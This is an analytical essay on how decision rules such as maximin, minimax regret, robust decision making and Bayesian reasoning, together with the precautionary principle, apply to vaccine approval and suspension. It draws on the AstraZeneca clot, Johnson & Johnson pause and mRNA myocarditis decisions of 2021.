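A person arguing for delay can therefore use maximin to support their case by listing a terrible vaccine injury, and an opponent can reverse the result by listing a worse consequence of infection. Anderson and Zachary (2022) argue in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios determine the answer when a planner sets a single quantity on a continuous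 scale, such as the share to vaccinate. In the example, the 73 percent depends only on the two states with late harms, and not on the state in which the vaccine is safe, which most experts thought most likely.

Defenders of these rules limit which scenarios can be considered. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) holds that the list should contain only credible states, based on data and plausible theory. The COVID-19 trials removed some states from the list, such as a common and deadly injury within weeks of vaccination. But the paper concedes that decision theory deals only with "known unknowns." Nobody had listed narcolepsy in 2009, so no rule could have taken it into account. A government can add "some harm nobody has thought of" to the list, but it must then invent a death toll, and under maximin that number could determine the whole policy.

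### Manski on approving vaccines

Manski had applied these rules to vaccines before the pandemic. *Vaccine Approvals and Mandates Under Uncertainty* (2014) considers a regulator who knows from trials how well a vaccine protects its recipients, but not how much it will protect others by slowing transmission. In one example, a quarter of the population would fall ill without the vaccine, the vaccine fully protects every recipient, and half the population will take it if it is approved. The decision depends on the cost of vaccinating one person, including side effects, relative to the cost of one case of illness.

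- If the cost is at most 0.25, approval is worthwhile even if it gives no protection to the unvaccinated.
- If it is above 0.5, approval is not worthwhile even if vaccinating half the population eliminates the disease.
- Between 0.25 and 0.5, the best choice depends on the unknown effect on transmission. Maximin rejects the vaccine throughout this range, and minimax regret approves it up to a cost of 0.375.

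In February 2021, Manski applied the same approach to COVID-19 in *Vaccination Planning Under Uncertainty*. Maximin now called for vaccinating everyone, and minimax regret for vaccinating about 74 percent. Maximin had previously been the more cautious rule about vaccination, but it became the less cautious one because the worst case was now a large epidemic. The paper notes that almost nothing was known about long-term side effects, yet it assumes that the loss from a vaccination is at most a fifth of the loss from a case of illness. If that upper limit were higher than the loss from a case, maximin would call for vaccinating nobody.

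These papers show how much the conclusion depends on inputs that a regulator might otherwise leave unstated. The FDA has declined to use formal decision analysis of this kind. In a 2013 document that Manski quotes, the agency objected that numerical weights for benefits and risks rest on judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary." He replies that the FDA has to weigh benefits and risks anyway and does not explain how. His reply is persuasive, since leaving out the numbers does not remove the judgments. But the FDA's concern is also reasonable, because a precise answer such as 74 percent can make a debatable assumption about side effects look like a finding.

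### Approval that grows with the evidence

Manski's *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007) makes a more ambitious proposal, that regulators change how much use of a new drug they permit as evidence comes in, applying minimax regret again each time. Under the usual system, almost nobody outside a trial can take a new drug before the FDA's decision, and afterward it is available either to any suitable patient or to nobody. Regulators can correct some mistaken approvals because continued use produces evidence, but mistaken rejections tend to be permanent because use stops.

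If doctors already know how well the old treatment works, the share of patients who get the new one is

share = (best possible result of new − result of old) ÷ (best possible result of new − worst possible result of new)

In his example, patients with a life-threatening disease survive an average of 3.5 of the next 5 years on the old treatment. At first nobody knows anything about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. The opening share is (5 − 3.5)/5, or 30 percent.

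| Years of evidence | Possible average survival on the new drug, in years | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share falls slightly after the first year, even though 10 percent of patients on the new drug have died, compared with 20 percent on the old one. It falls because the rule draws no inference from the first year about later years, and so still allows for the possibility that every remaining patient will die in the second. Most doctors would rightly think that a drug that halves deaths in its first year deserves wider use, so refusing to use probabilities can mean ignoring useful evidence.

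Using the rule fully would require assigning patients to treatments at random, so Manski also describes a version that the FDA could adopt more easily. Companies would run longer phase 3 trials that measure the outcomes patients care about. Meanwhile, they could sell a limited quantity of the drug under a temporary license. The FDA would revise the limit, perhaps yearly, with advice from outside experts on which results were still possible. At the end of the trial, the FDA would either fully approve the drug or ban it.

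For a vaccine in an epidemic, the limit could rise too slowly. If a harm could take five years to appear, the limit might stay low for years while people died of the infection. In the two-state table, if the vaccine is safe, vaccinating only 47 percent of people leads to 474 more deaths per million than vaccinating everyone.

### Objections to partial approval

One objection to partial approval is that a lottery might give one person the vaccine and make another wait, even if they are the same age, equally healthy and equally exposed to the virus. Manski answers that both had the same chance of getting the vaccine beforehand. He points out that Americans have accepted lotteries for the military draft and for residence permits, and that clinical trials assign patients at random when doctors do not know which treatment is better.

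These precedents are weaker than they look. Trial participants agree to random assignment, but the people who lose this lottery would not have been asked. A draft lottery distributes a burden that only some people need to bear, whereas here the government might be withholding doses it already has. Manski's license scheme avoids an official lottery, but prices, insurers and doctors would then determine who gets the limited supply. He acknowledges that it would produce less informative evidence than random assignment.

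Enforcement is another problem. Manski thinks monitoring total pharmacy sales would be fairly simple, but separate limits for different kinds of patients would be harder to police. Governments distributed the COVID-19 vaccines themselves, so they could easily have counted doses. Turning away willing people while usable doses sat in freezers would have been much harder.

It is also doubtful whether regret is a good reason for a policy. The word suggests an emotion, but Manski uses it only for how far a choice falls short of the best one. Minimax regret has one clear advantage over maximin. Suppose that in one possible state of the world, a new variant of the virus kills 5,000 people per million if the government offers the vaccine and 4,990 if it waits. Under maximin, the government would wait to avoid those 10 extra deaths, even if offering the vaccine would save hundreds or thousands of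 people in every other state. Minimax regret gives the variant little weight because the choice makes little difference in that state.

Anderson and Zachary tested the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. Someone who knew that the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325, so in this simple setting minimax regret did almost as well without using the probabilities.

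But minimax regret can also change its choice when someone adds an option that nobody will take. If the 2,000 deaths in the two-state table were 1,950 and the government had to treat everyone alike, it would wait, because the greatest regret would be 900 deaths for waiting and 950 for offering the vaccine. Suppose another company then proposed a vaccine that would lead to no deaths if it is safe and 5,000 if it has a late harm. The government would reject this vaccine, but the proposal would raise the greatest regret of waiting to 1,000, so the government would now offer the original vaccine. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could exploit this by submitting proposals just to change the result. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that this is no reason to dismiss the rule, because it still never selects a dominated option. But that does not explain why an unwanted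 second vaccine should affect whether people get the first.

There is a better argument for diversification than minimizing regret. Manski imagines a deadly disease with two treatments, one that saves everyone who takes it and one that saves nobody. Giving each treatment to half the population ensures that half survive. A planner who only counts expected survivors would give everyone the treatment that seemed slightly more promising, and accept an almost even chance that everyone dies. A planner who maximizes expected utility could also split the population, if they regarded losing everyone as more than twice as bad as losing half. This argument for diversification is strong when a mistake could destroy a whole society, but much weaker for the late harm in the table, which would kill about 0.2 percent of the people vaccinated.

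### Priority by age and occupation

Governments put old people and health care workers first because those groups needed the scarce doses most, not to hedge between vaccination and delay. The objection to treating similar people differently was weaker here, because those groups' needs differed from other people's.

Applying minimax regret separately to each age group produces a similar order. The next table assumes a 10 percent chance of infection, the central fatality rates of Brazeau and colleagues, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of deaths, and the same late harm as before (1,900 extra deaths per million recipients).

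| Age | Deaths if the group waits | Deaths if vaccinated, safe vaccine | Deaths if vaccinated, late harm | Share vaccinated under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 30 | 3 | 1,903 | 1.4% |
| 55–59 | 600 | 60 | 1,960 | 28% |
| 80–84 | 5,660 | 566 | 2,466 | 100% |

For the oldest group, vaccination is better even if the vaccine has the late harm, so there is no reason to hedge by vaccinating some of them later. Differences between people would therefore account for most of the variation in vaccination timing, and lotteries would be needed only within the younger groups.

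Letting people choose would further reduce the need for lotteries. In *Discussant Remarks on “Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification”*, the economist Jeffrey Smith (2006) argued that the best way to allocate a treatment depends on how much people differ and on who knows about the differences. A health ministry knows people's ages, but it may not know who lives with an infected relative or can work from home. Opening vaccination by age and occupation and then letting people decide used both the ministry's knowledge and their own. It provided weaker evidence than a lottery, because those who came early differed from those who waited.

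In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) argued that US states should not all adopt the same pandemic policy when nobody knew which was best, because variation limits the damage from a mistake and helps everyone learn. He conceded that states do not choose their policies at random, which makes the results harder to interpret. Britain and the United States diversified in this way without planning to when Britain spaced doses 12 weeks apart and the United States kept to the trial schedule.

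### Robust decision making

Analysts use robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed, to find options that do acceptably well across many scenarios instead of the best option for one forecast. They model how each of several policies would turn out in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. They set a standard for an acceptable result, look for the conditions in which each policy fails to meet it, and redesign the policies to remove those weaknesses.

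Suppose that the standard is no more than 1,600 deaths per million in any of the three states. Offering the vaccine to everyone fails if it has a late harm, and waiting fails if infection has one. An analyst might then propose vaccinating people in stages and stopping if a harm appears. If that harm would become visible by the time half the population had been vaccinated, and the stages caused no delay, the results would be:

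| Policy | The vaccine is safe | The vaccine has a late harm | Infection has a late harm | Meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to all | 100 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Offer to 54% | 514 | 1,541 | 1,541 | Yes |
| Offer in stages, stop if harm appears | 100 | 1,500 | 300 | Yes |

The staged policy beats the fixed 54 percent in every state. The method's main attraction is that it leads people to look for better options, such as this one, instead of arguing over the existing ones. But if the harm appeared only after everyone had been vaccinated, the staged policy would do no better than offering the vaccine to everyone at once.

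The standard is also a matter of judgment. Offering the vaccine to everyone would pass with a limit of 2,000 deaths, but no policy in the table would pass with a limit of 1,400. Analysts who instead count the scenarios in which a policy passes treat all the scenarios as equally important, which is close to giving them equal probabilities.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with subjective probabilities and update them on evidence, argue that people's choices imply probabilities even when they don't state any. In the two-state table, a government that makes everyone wait acts as though the chance of a late harm were at least 47 percent. If its officials think the chance is closer to 5 percent, they should explain why they are acting as though it were nine times as high.

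A theorem published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 supports this argument. It shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. Minimax regret violates one condition in this line of work, which is that an option nobody takes should not affect the choice between the others.

The claim that every choice implies probabilities is too strong, however. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options whose costs in three scenarios are (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0). Minimax picks the first because its worst cost, 4, is the lowest of the three, but no set of probabilities makes that option the cheapest on average. A Bayesian can reply that this counts against the choice, because using each of the other two options for half the population would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is less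 in every scenario. This reply works only if the population can be divided.

Savage's theorem also doesn't show that the implied probabilities are well founded. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that they are mathematical constructions from a pattern of choices and need not match anything in the world. Other theorists have derived minimax regret from different conditions, so the mathematics alone cannot settle which rule is rational. Manski argues that a probability is itself a form of knowledge, which a planner may not have. Bayesians sometimes suggest a default set of probabilities for such cases, but they disagree on which one to use.

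### Agreeing on a choice without agreeing on a number

Bayesians are right that a scenario's likelihood should affect how much weight it gets. Otherwise, anyone can control the decision by adding a frightening enough possibility. But their critics are right that a public body often has no probability that all parties would accept, and that searching for robust options can turn up a better policy than any of those first proposed.

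A government can use both points by calculating the break-even probability and checking whether all credible estimates fall on the same side of it. In the table by age, the break-even probability for people aged 55 to 59 is 28 percent. Someone who puts the chance of the late harm at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 20 can both support vaccinating this group, although their estimates differ by a factor of 50. For people in their early twenties, the break-even probability is 1.4 percent, so the same two people would disagree.

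For young adults, that disagreement is mostly about how severe a late harm could still be, given the evidence. If the worst credible late harm were as common as narcolepsy after Pandemrix, and every case were as bad as a death, the break-even probability would rise from 1.4 to about 43 percent. The two people would then agree again, even if neither changed their estimate of how likely a late harm was.

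## Precaution and early reports of harm

The late harm in those tables was invented, but in March 2021 European governments had to respond to reports of a real one, an unusual kind of blood clot in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's vaccine. Many suspended the vaccine while they investigated. Grimes notes in *Balancing benefits and potential risks of vaccination* that regulators across Europe cited the precautionary principle as their reason.

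### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that allow or require protective measures before scientists have established a harm. It originated in German air pollution law in the 1970s.

Under weak versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. According to the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The term "cost-effective" allows for considering a precaution's costs. Few people object to this version of the principle, but it gives little guidance, since a government that suspended the vaccine and one that kept using it could both have accepted it.

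Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action and shift the burden of proof. The best known comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. According to the conference statement, quoted in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022), when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some causal links "are not fully established scientifically." The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. By this standard, a regulator can suspend a vaccine without showing that it causes clots, and whoever wants vaccination to continue has to show that it doesn't.

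The United Nations World Charter for Nature goes further and states that activities "should not proceed" when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. A government following that rule could not have authorized a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020.

The European Commission limits the precautionary principle to cases where someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists cannot yet determine the risk with enough certainty. This excludes general worries about harms that nobody has thought of. It also means the principle stops applying once scientists have a reasonable estimate of the risk. On this reading, it applied to the clots for only a few weeks.

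### Whether the principle forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that there are risks on every side of most regulatory choices, so a strong version forbids whatever a government might do. In March 2021, one could apply the Wingspread rule twice:

1. Continuing to vaccinate might cause fatal clots, and nobody has shown that it won't. Governments should therefore suspend the vaccine.
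2. Suspending the vaccine might cause deaths from COVID-19, and nobody has shown that it won't. Governments should therefore not suspend it.

By mid-March vaccination was already under way, so suspending it was a new activity. The rule would therefore apply to the suspension even if, as a supporter of suspension could answer, it covers only new activities and not an epidemic that was already there.

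Defenders of the principle have two better replies. The first is consistency, which means that a government may take a precaution only if the same rule, applied to the precaution's own dangers, would not forbid it. The second is proportionality, which means that the measure should match how grave and how plausible the harm is, so a handful of reports might justify a warning or an age limit before a complete halt. These replies remove the contradiction but make the principle less distinctive. When both options might kill people, a government can meet these requirements only by comparing the sizes of the two risks, as an ordinary risk-benefit analysis does.

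What can remain is extra weight on one kind of harm. Pugh and colleagues reject "simple precaution," which gives avoiding vaccine injuries absolute priority over any benefit and so resembles maximin. They take more seriously a version that requires the benefits to exceed the harms by some margin. One way to write it is

use the vaccine if expected benefit > w × expected harm

When w = 1, this is the ordinary comparison, and as w grows without limit, it becomes simple precaution. Pugh and colleagues concede that any particular margin may be arbitrary. Still, requiring a government to state its w would at least show how cautious it was being and let others check whether it applied the same w elsewhere.

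### Why one kind of clot stood out

AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee adenovirus to carry the gene for the coronavirus protein into cells. Austria suspended one batch on March 7, and Denmark paused the whole vaccine on March 11. That week the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, which regulates vaccines in Germany, wrote in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that it saw no evidence that the vaccine had caused a death in Denmark. It cited 30 reports of clots among more than 5 million people vaccinated in Europe. On March 15 the institute recommended that Germany suspend the vaccine too. By the next day 17 EU countries had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*.

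The German reversal was less erratic than it looks, because the first statement was about all clots and the second was about a very rare type, cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, in which a clot blocks the veins that drain the brain. The German patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, which made their cases even more unusual.

To compare reports with the background rate, investigators calculate how many cases coincidence should produce:

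expected cases = people vaccinated × background rate × length of the period after vaccination

The European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) gives the inputs by age. For the 5.5 million Europeans vaccinated by March 7, they imply about 665 clotting disorders of all kinds within 14 days, but only about 3 cerebral venous clots. Ten extra cases would more than quadruple the number of cerebral venous clots but would raise the total for all clotting disorders by only 1.5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

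By March 16 the EMA had 191 reports of clots from the European Economic Area, far fewer than would be expected by chance. The low count does not show that the vaccine prevented clots, because doctors do not report every clot in an elderly patient and reports arrive late. The comparison ruled out a large overall increase, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) had seven reports of the rare type of blood clot after about 1.6 million vaccinations, when it would have expected about one. With one expected case, chance alone would produce seven or more about once in 12,000 times. *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (EMA, 2021), a statement from March 18, reported 12 cases among people under 50, compared with 1.35 expected, and no similar excess among older people.

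There were reasons to doubt the signal. Researchers had chosen which illness to test after seeing the cases, so the figure of 1 in 12,000 overstates the evidence. Doctors may also have looked harder for clots in vaccinated patients, and COVID-19 itself causes clots, so rates from before the pandemic could be too low a baseline. Published background rates ranged from 2 to almost 16 cases per million people per year, but the German estimate of one expected case corresponds to the top of that range. Norway had also reported three patients with the same combination, all within ten days of vaccination, and the combination closely resembled a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin.

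On April 7 the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect. It had reviewed 62 cases in the brain and 24 in the veins of the abdomen, all reported by March 22. Eighteen of the patients had died, according to the agency's statement in Europaudvalget's *Orienteringsbrev vedr. Covid-19-vaccinen fra AstraZeneca* (2021), a briefing for the Danish parliament. About 25 million people had received the vaccine by March 22, so there was about 1 reported case per 290,000 people. At that rate, by the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 870,000 vaccinated participants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

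The agency had counted only 18 cerebral cases by March 16, but six days later the count was 62. The number of people vaccinated grew far less, so most of the increase must have come from doctors recognizing and reporting cases. An early count can therefore be much too low, although publicity can also lead to reports of some coincidental cases.

### Germany, Denmark and Britain

| | Germany | Denmark | Britain |
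|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Suspended the vaccine | Paused the vaccine | Kept using it |
| Next decision | March 31: only people over 60 and priority groups | April 14: ended its use | April 7: another vaccine for people under 30 |
| Later | Early May: dropped the age limit | | Raised the age limit to 40 |

Britain's regulator told the EMA on March 16 that it had found four possible cases of the rare clot after 11 million doses, compared with about four per million doses in Germany. It concluded that the benefits far outweighed any possible risk. That was sound for the people then being offered the vaccine, since England was inviting those aged 56 and over. But the count was far too low. Grimes reports 93 cerebral cases in 22.6 million doses by April 28, which is 11 times the March rate.

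Most EU countries had given this vaccine mainly to people under 60, so the clots were a greater concern there. Germany set its age limit while the EMA still said in *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* that it had found no specific risk factor, such as age. The agency had some reason for caution, since a vaccine given mostly to younger people will be followed by more illnesses in younger people. But comparing reports with the number expected in each age group corrects for this, and the agency's own comparison had already pointed to people under 50. Germany's age limit was a proportionate response to that evidence. Germany dropped the limit in May to speed up vaccination, not because new evidence showed that young adults were safe from the clots.

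Denmark justified dropping the vaccine by saying that it had better alternatives. Huang (2022), in *Uncertainty, Vaccination, and the Duties of Liberal States*, objects that nobody could reliably rank the vaccines, because their trials took place at different times, in different countries and against different variants. She adds that withdrawing a vaccine forces people to risk infection when they might prefer to risk a clot. The first objection weakens claims about which vaccine prevented more illness, but it doesn't apply to the risk of clots, which had not appeared as a problem with the mRNA vaccines. The second objection is stronger, but how strong it is depends on how long people had to wait for another vaccine.

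### What a suspension costs

Pugh and colleagues propose a test with four factors for estimating the harm done by a suspension:

- how many people will get vaccinated later, or not at all, because of it;
- how likely those people are to die if they catch the virus;
- how common the virus is at the time;
- how many people have had one dose and are waiting for the second.

The first three give the number of extra deaths, which is the number of people delayed times the added risk of death from the delay for each person, calculated as in the earlier example of the 72-year-old.

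Pugh and colleagues cite an average European prevalence of 0.434 percent at the time of the suspensions. If an infection stays detectable for about two weeks, roughly 0.2 percent of people caught the virus each week. The table is based on that rate, an efficacy of 85 percent, and Grimes's late-April estimates for the clots: about 1 case in 50,000 people aged 18 to 39, half that rate at other ages, and death in a fifth of cases.

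| Age | Fatality rate if infected | Extra COVID-19 deaths per million for each week of delay | Clot deaths avoided per million by switching vaccines | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.04% | 0.7 | 4 | 6 weeks |
| 55–59 | 0.3% | 5 | 2 | 3 days |
| 70–74 | 1.7% | 29 | 2 | 12 hours |
| Over 80 | 8.3% | 141 | 2 | 2 hours |

A suspension of a week or more was therefore reasonable for young adults who could then get a different vaccine, but harmful for old people. Regulators did not have these clot estimates in mid-March, but the conclusion for old people didn't depend on them. Even if regulators had assumed 1 clot per 100,000 vaccinations, the rate that the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) published on March 19, and had treated every case as fatal, a 72-year-old should have waited no more than about two and a half days.

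How long people could reasonably wait for another vaccine depended heavily on how common the virus was. Prevalence in European countries ranged from 0.015 to 1.521 percent. People in their late fifties could reasonably have waited 11 weeks at the lowest prevalence, but less than a day at the highest. Two governments with the same evidence about clots could therefore be right to make opposite decisions.

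The number of people whose vaccination is delayed depends on the supply of other vaccines and on how many people lose confidence and refuse later. Australia was especially vulnerable to delays because it had planned to manufacture 50 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine. France advised people under its age limit who had received one dose to take a different vaccine for their second, although there were no direct data on that combination at the time. A short pause probably did little harm to people waiting for a second dose, because AstraZeneca's vaccine seemed to work better with a longer gap between doses.

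Grimes recommends "cautious vigilance" instead of suspension, which means continuing to vaccinate while watching recipients for warning signs and updating the policy as evidence comes in. The EMA's safety committee did something similar on March 18, when it voted 31 to 1 to add a warning about the clots and their symptoms. This approach delays almost no vaccinations, but unlike an age limit, which prevents the injury, it helps only if doctors can treat the injury once they recognize it.

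### One verdict for all ages

In April the EMA concluded that the benefits of AstraZeneca's vaccine outweighed its risks for adults of all ages, while Britain advised offering people under 30 a different vaccine. Pugh and colleagues report estimates by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk. The figures are per 100,000 people, and the benefits are counted over 16 weeks.

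| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low exposure to the virus | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high exposure | Clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

If a clot is about as bad as an intensive-care admission, then at low exposure the vaccine has a net benefit of 13.9 for people in their sixties and a net harm of 0.3 for people in their twenties. The average for a whole population is

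average net benefit = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × its net benefit)

If the two groups are the same size, the average benefit is 6.8. It would still be positive if 97 percent of the population were in their twenties. The vaccine's benefits can therefore outweigh its risks for the population as a whole even if nearly everyone would be better off without it, because a large gain for a few people outweighs a small loss for each of the rest. Vaccinating only the older group would do better than vaccinating everyone.

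The margin w shows how cautious each policy was. At high exposure, the vaccine prevented about six admissions per clot among people in their twenties, so a government would have to set w above 6 to justify withholding it from them. For people in their sixties, w would have to be above 70 even at low exposure. Denmark's decision to stop using the vaccine at every age is hard to defend on this basis unless other vaccines were available almost immediately.

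These figures leave out the protection of other people, which might justify vaccinating a group that expects a small net harm. Pugh and colleagues consider three policies. The first requires a vaccine to benefit the group that receives it, which would stop a 25-year-old from accepting a small risk to protect a frail parent. The second counts the total benefit to everyone, which might expose young people to large risks for the sake of others. The third combines the two, and Pugh and colleagues expect it to have the widest support. It allows a vaccine with little or no direct benefit if the total benefit is high enough and the recipient's own expected loss stays within a limit. Britain could avoid most of this dilemma because it had other vaccines to offer people under 30.

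### The Johnson and Johnson pause

The United States was not using AstraZeneca's vaccine, but Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine also relied on an adenovirus. On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing its use after six recipients developed the same rare cerebral clots with low platelets. About seven million doses had been given by then, according to Brookings' *The Johnson and Johnson vaccine pause and the challenge of risk assessment*.

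The pause lasted ten days. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, describe the evidence that the committee, which advises the US government on vaccine use, considered on April 23. There were now 15 confirmed cases and three deaths, and 13 of the patients were women aged 18 to 49. The committee compared vaccination with a month of going without it, per million doses:

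| | Hospitalizations prevented | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented | Clot cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 56 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 661 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 760 | 471 | 0 |

It voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

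A person deciding whether to take the vaccine needs to compare it with their other options. Brookings instead compares the clot risk with the risk of dying on the roads, which is about 12 in 100,000 a year for Americans. That is of little use for this decision, because declining the vaccine doesn't make anyone drive more or less. Compared with no vaccine, Johnson & Johnson's was a good choice even for a 35-year-old woman. But if she could get Pfizer's or Moderna's the same week, she could have the protection without the clot risk. The committee's table could not show this, because it compared the vaccine only with going unvaccinated.

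The American pause also did less harm than the European ones because other vaccines were available. It most affected people whom health departments had trouble reaching for a second dose, such as homeless and homebound people. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment for other clots. Later data gave no sign that this saved lives. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that 5 of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did 3 of the 15 vaccinated after it, though these numbers are too small to show that outcomes got worse. The committee had known of fewer than half of the 39 earlier cases when it voted.

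The early pattern by sex also changed. In April, none of the 15 cases reported since the vaccine's release was in a man, although one man had developed the clots during the trial. By the end of August, 17 of the 54 patients were men, and the share who were women under 50 had fallen from 87 percent to about half. Women under 50 still faced the highest risk, but a restriction aimed only at them would have missed many cases. The April cases had established that a risk existed, but there were too few of them to show exactly who faced it.

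In December 2021 the committee voted 15 to 0 to prefer the mRNA vaccines for all adults. By then it knew of eight deaths from the clots in 14.1 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. It estimated that, for every million women aged 18 to 49 vaccinated, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine would prevent 3,729 hospitalizations over 180 days and cause 8 cases of the clots and 5 of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The mRNA vaccines would prevent 4,700 hospitalizations and cause 2 cases of heart inflammation. The committee still considered Johnson & Johnson's vaccine better than none. Since April, it had received new safety data, and the United States now had plenty of the other vaccines.

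### Heart inflammation in young men

The mRNA vaccines caused rare cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can bring on chest pain and shortness of breath. In July 2021 the EMA listed it as a side effect after reviewing 145 cases in Europe, where about 197 million doses had been given, according to *Acute myocarditis following Comirnaty vaccination in a healthy man*. That is fewer than one reported case per million doses. In the United States, the rate among boys aged 12 to 17 was 62.8 reports per million second doses. The two systems count differently, but most of the gap arises because the European figure averages over everyone vaccinated.

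*Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) presents the US committee's comparison from June. The comparison assumes 95 percent effectiveness and late-May infection rates, and counts benefits over 120 days. The figures are per million second doses, and the last column shows hospitalizations prevented divided by the midpoint of the range of expected myocarditis cases.

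| Group | Hospitalizations prevented | Deaths prevented | Myocarditis cases expected | Hospitalizations prevented per myocarditis case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males 12–17 | 215 | 2 | 56–69 | 3.4 |
| Males 18–24 | 530 | 3 | 45–56 | 10 |
| Males 25–29 | 936 | 13 | 15–18 | 57 |
| Males 30 and over | 4,598 | 700 | 3–4 | 1,300 |
| Females 12–17 | 183 | 1 | 8–10 | 20 |
| Females 18–24 | 1,127 | 13 | 4–5 | 250 |
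| Females 25–29 | 1,459 | 4 | 2 | 730 |
| Females 30 and over | 3,484 | 347 | 1 | 3,500 |

The committee concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks in every group. Most myocarditis cases were mild. Of 323 confirmed patients under 30, 309 went to the hospital, but none was known to have died. The comparison also left out long COVID and any benefit after the 120 days, both of which would favor vaccination.

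For teenage boys, though, the margin was small enough that the conclusion depended on the assumptions. If their risk of hospitalization from COVID-19 fell by about 70 percent, the number of hospitalizations prevented would equal the number of myocarditis cases. For men over 30, the risk would have to fall by more than 99.9 percent for the two numbers to be equal. A government with w = 10 would withhold the vaccine from boys aged 12 to 17 and offer it to girls of the same age.

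The comparison also credits the vaccine with the full benefit of two doses over none, but 76 percent of the reported myocarditis cases with a known dose followed the second. For a boy who has already had one dose, the relevant benefit is the added protection from the second. Suppose that one dose prevents 80 percent of hospitalizations and two prevent 95 percent. The second dose then accounts for 15/95 of the benefit, or about 34 hospitalizations prevented per million boys, compared with 56 to 69 cases of myocarditis. For men over 30, it still prevents about 730 hospitalizations, compared with 3 or 4 cases of myocarditis. If one dose prevented only 50 percent of hospitalizations, because of a new variant or fading immunity, the second would prevent about 100 among the boys and be worthwhile again.

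Britain took a more gradual course with teenagers. In August 2021 the JCVI advised a first dose for healthy 16- and 17-year-olds and left the second for later. In September it declined to recommend vaccinating all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it judged the benefit only slightly greater than the known harms. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations then advised one dose for that age group, after also considering disruption to schooling. If one dose is 80 percent effective, starting with one dose kept about five-sixths of the short-term benefit and avoided most of the myocarditis, while doctors learned more about how the affected boys recovered.

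## Harm caused by acting and harm allowed by delay

When the JCVI declined in September 2021 to recommend vaccinating all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds, it said that the British public "places a higher relative value on safety compared to benefits." The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk* (2021), objects that a vaccine's benefit, protection from a disease, is also a form of safety. The committee was comparing the vaccine's danger to children with the disease's. The remaining difference is that officials would have helped to cause any harm from the vaccine, but only failed to prevent harm from the disease.

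### Two errors and the blame for them

A regulator can allow a product that does more harm than good, or withhold one that would do more good than harm. Writers on drug regulation often call these type I and type II errors, after the statistical terms for false positives and false negatives. Thalidomide is the standard example of a type I error. Germany may have made a type II error when it initially refused to give AstraZeneca's vaccine to people over 65 because it lacked evidence about that age group, which was the most likely to die of the infection.

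The two errors do not match the distinction between acting and not acting, because a regulator can let a product injure patients in either way. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* calls approving a faulty drug an error of commission and failing to respond to evidence of its side effects an error of omission.

Among people given Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by the end of August 2021, US officials could identify eight who had died of clots. Nobody could make a similar list of people who died because a vaccine arrived late. At the infection rates of March 2021, delaying vaccination by a week for a million people in their early seventies would have led to about 29 extra deaths, but these would have been indistinguishable from the other COVID-19 deaths in that age group, which families blamed on the virus.

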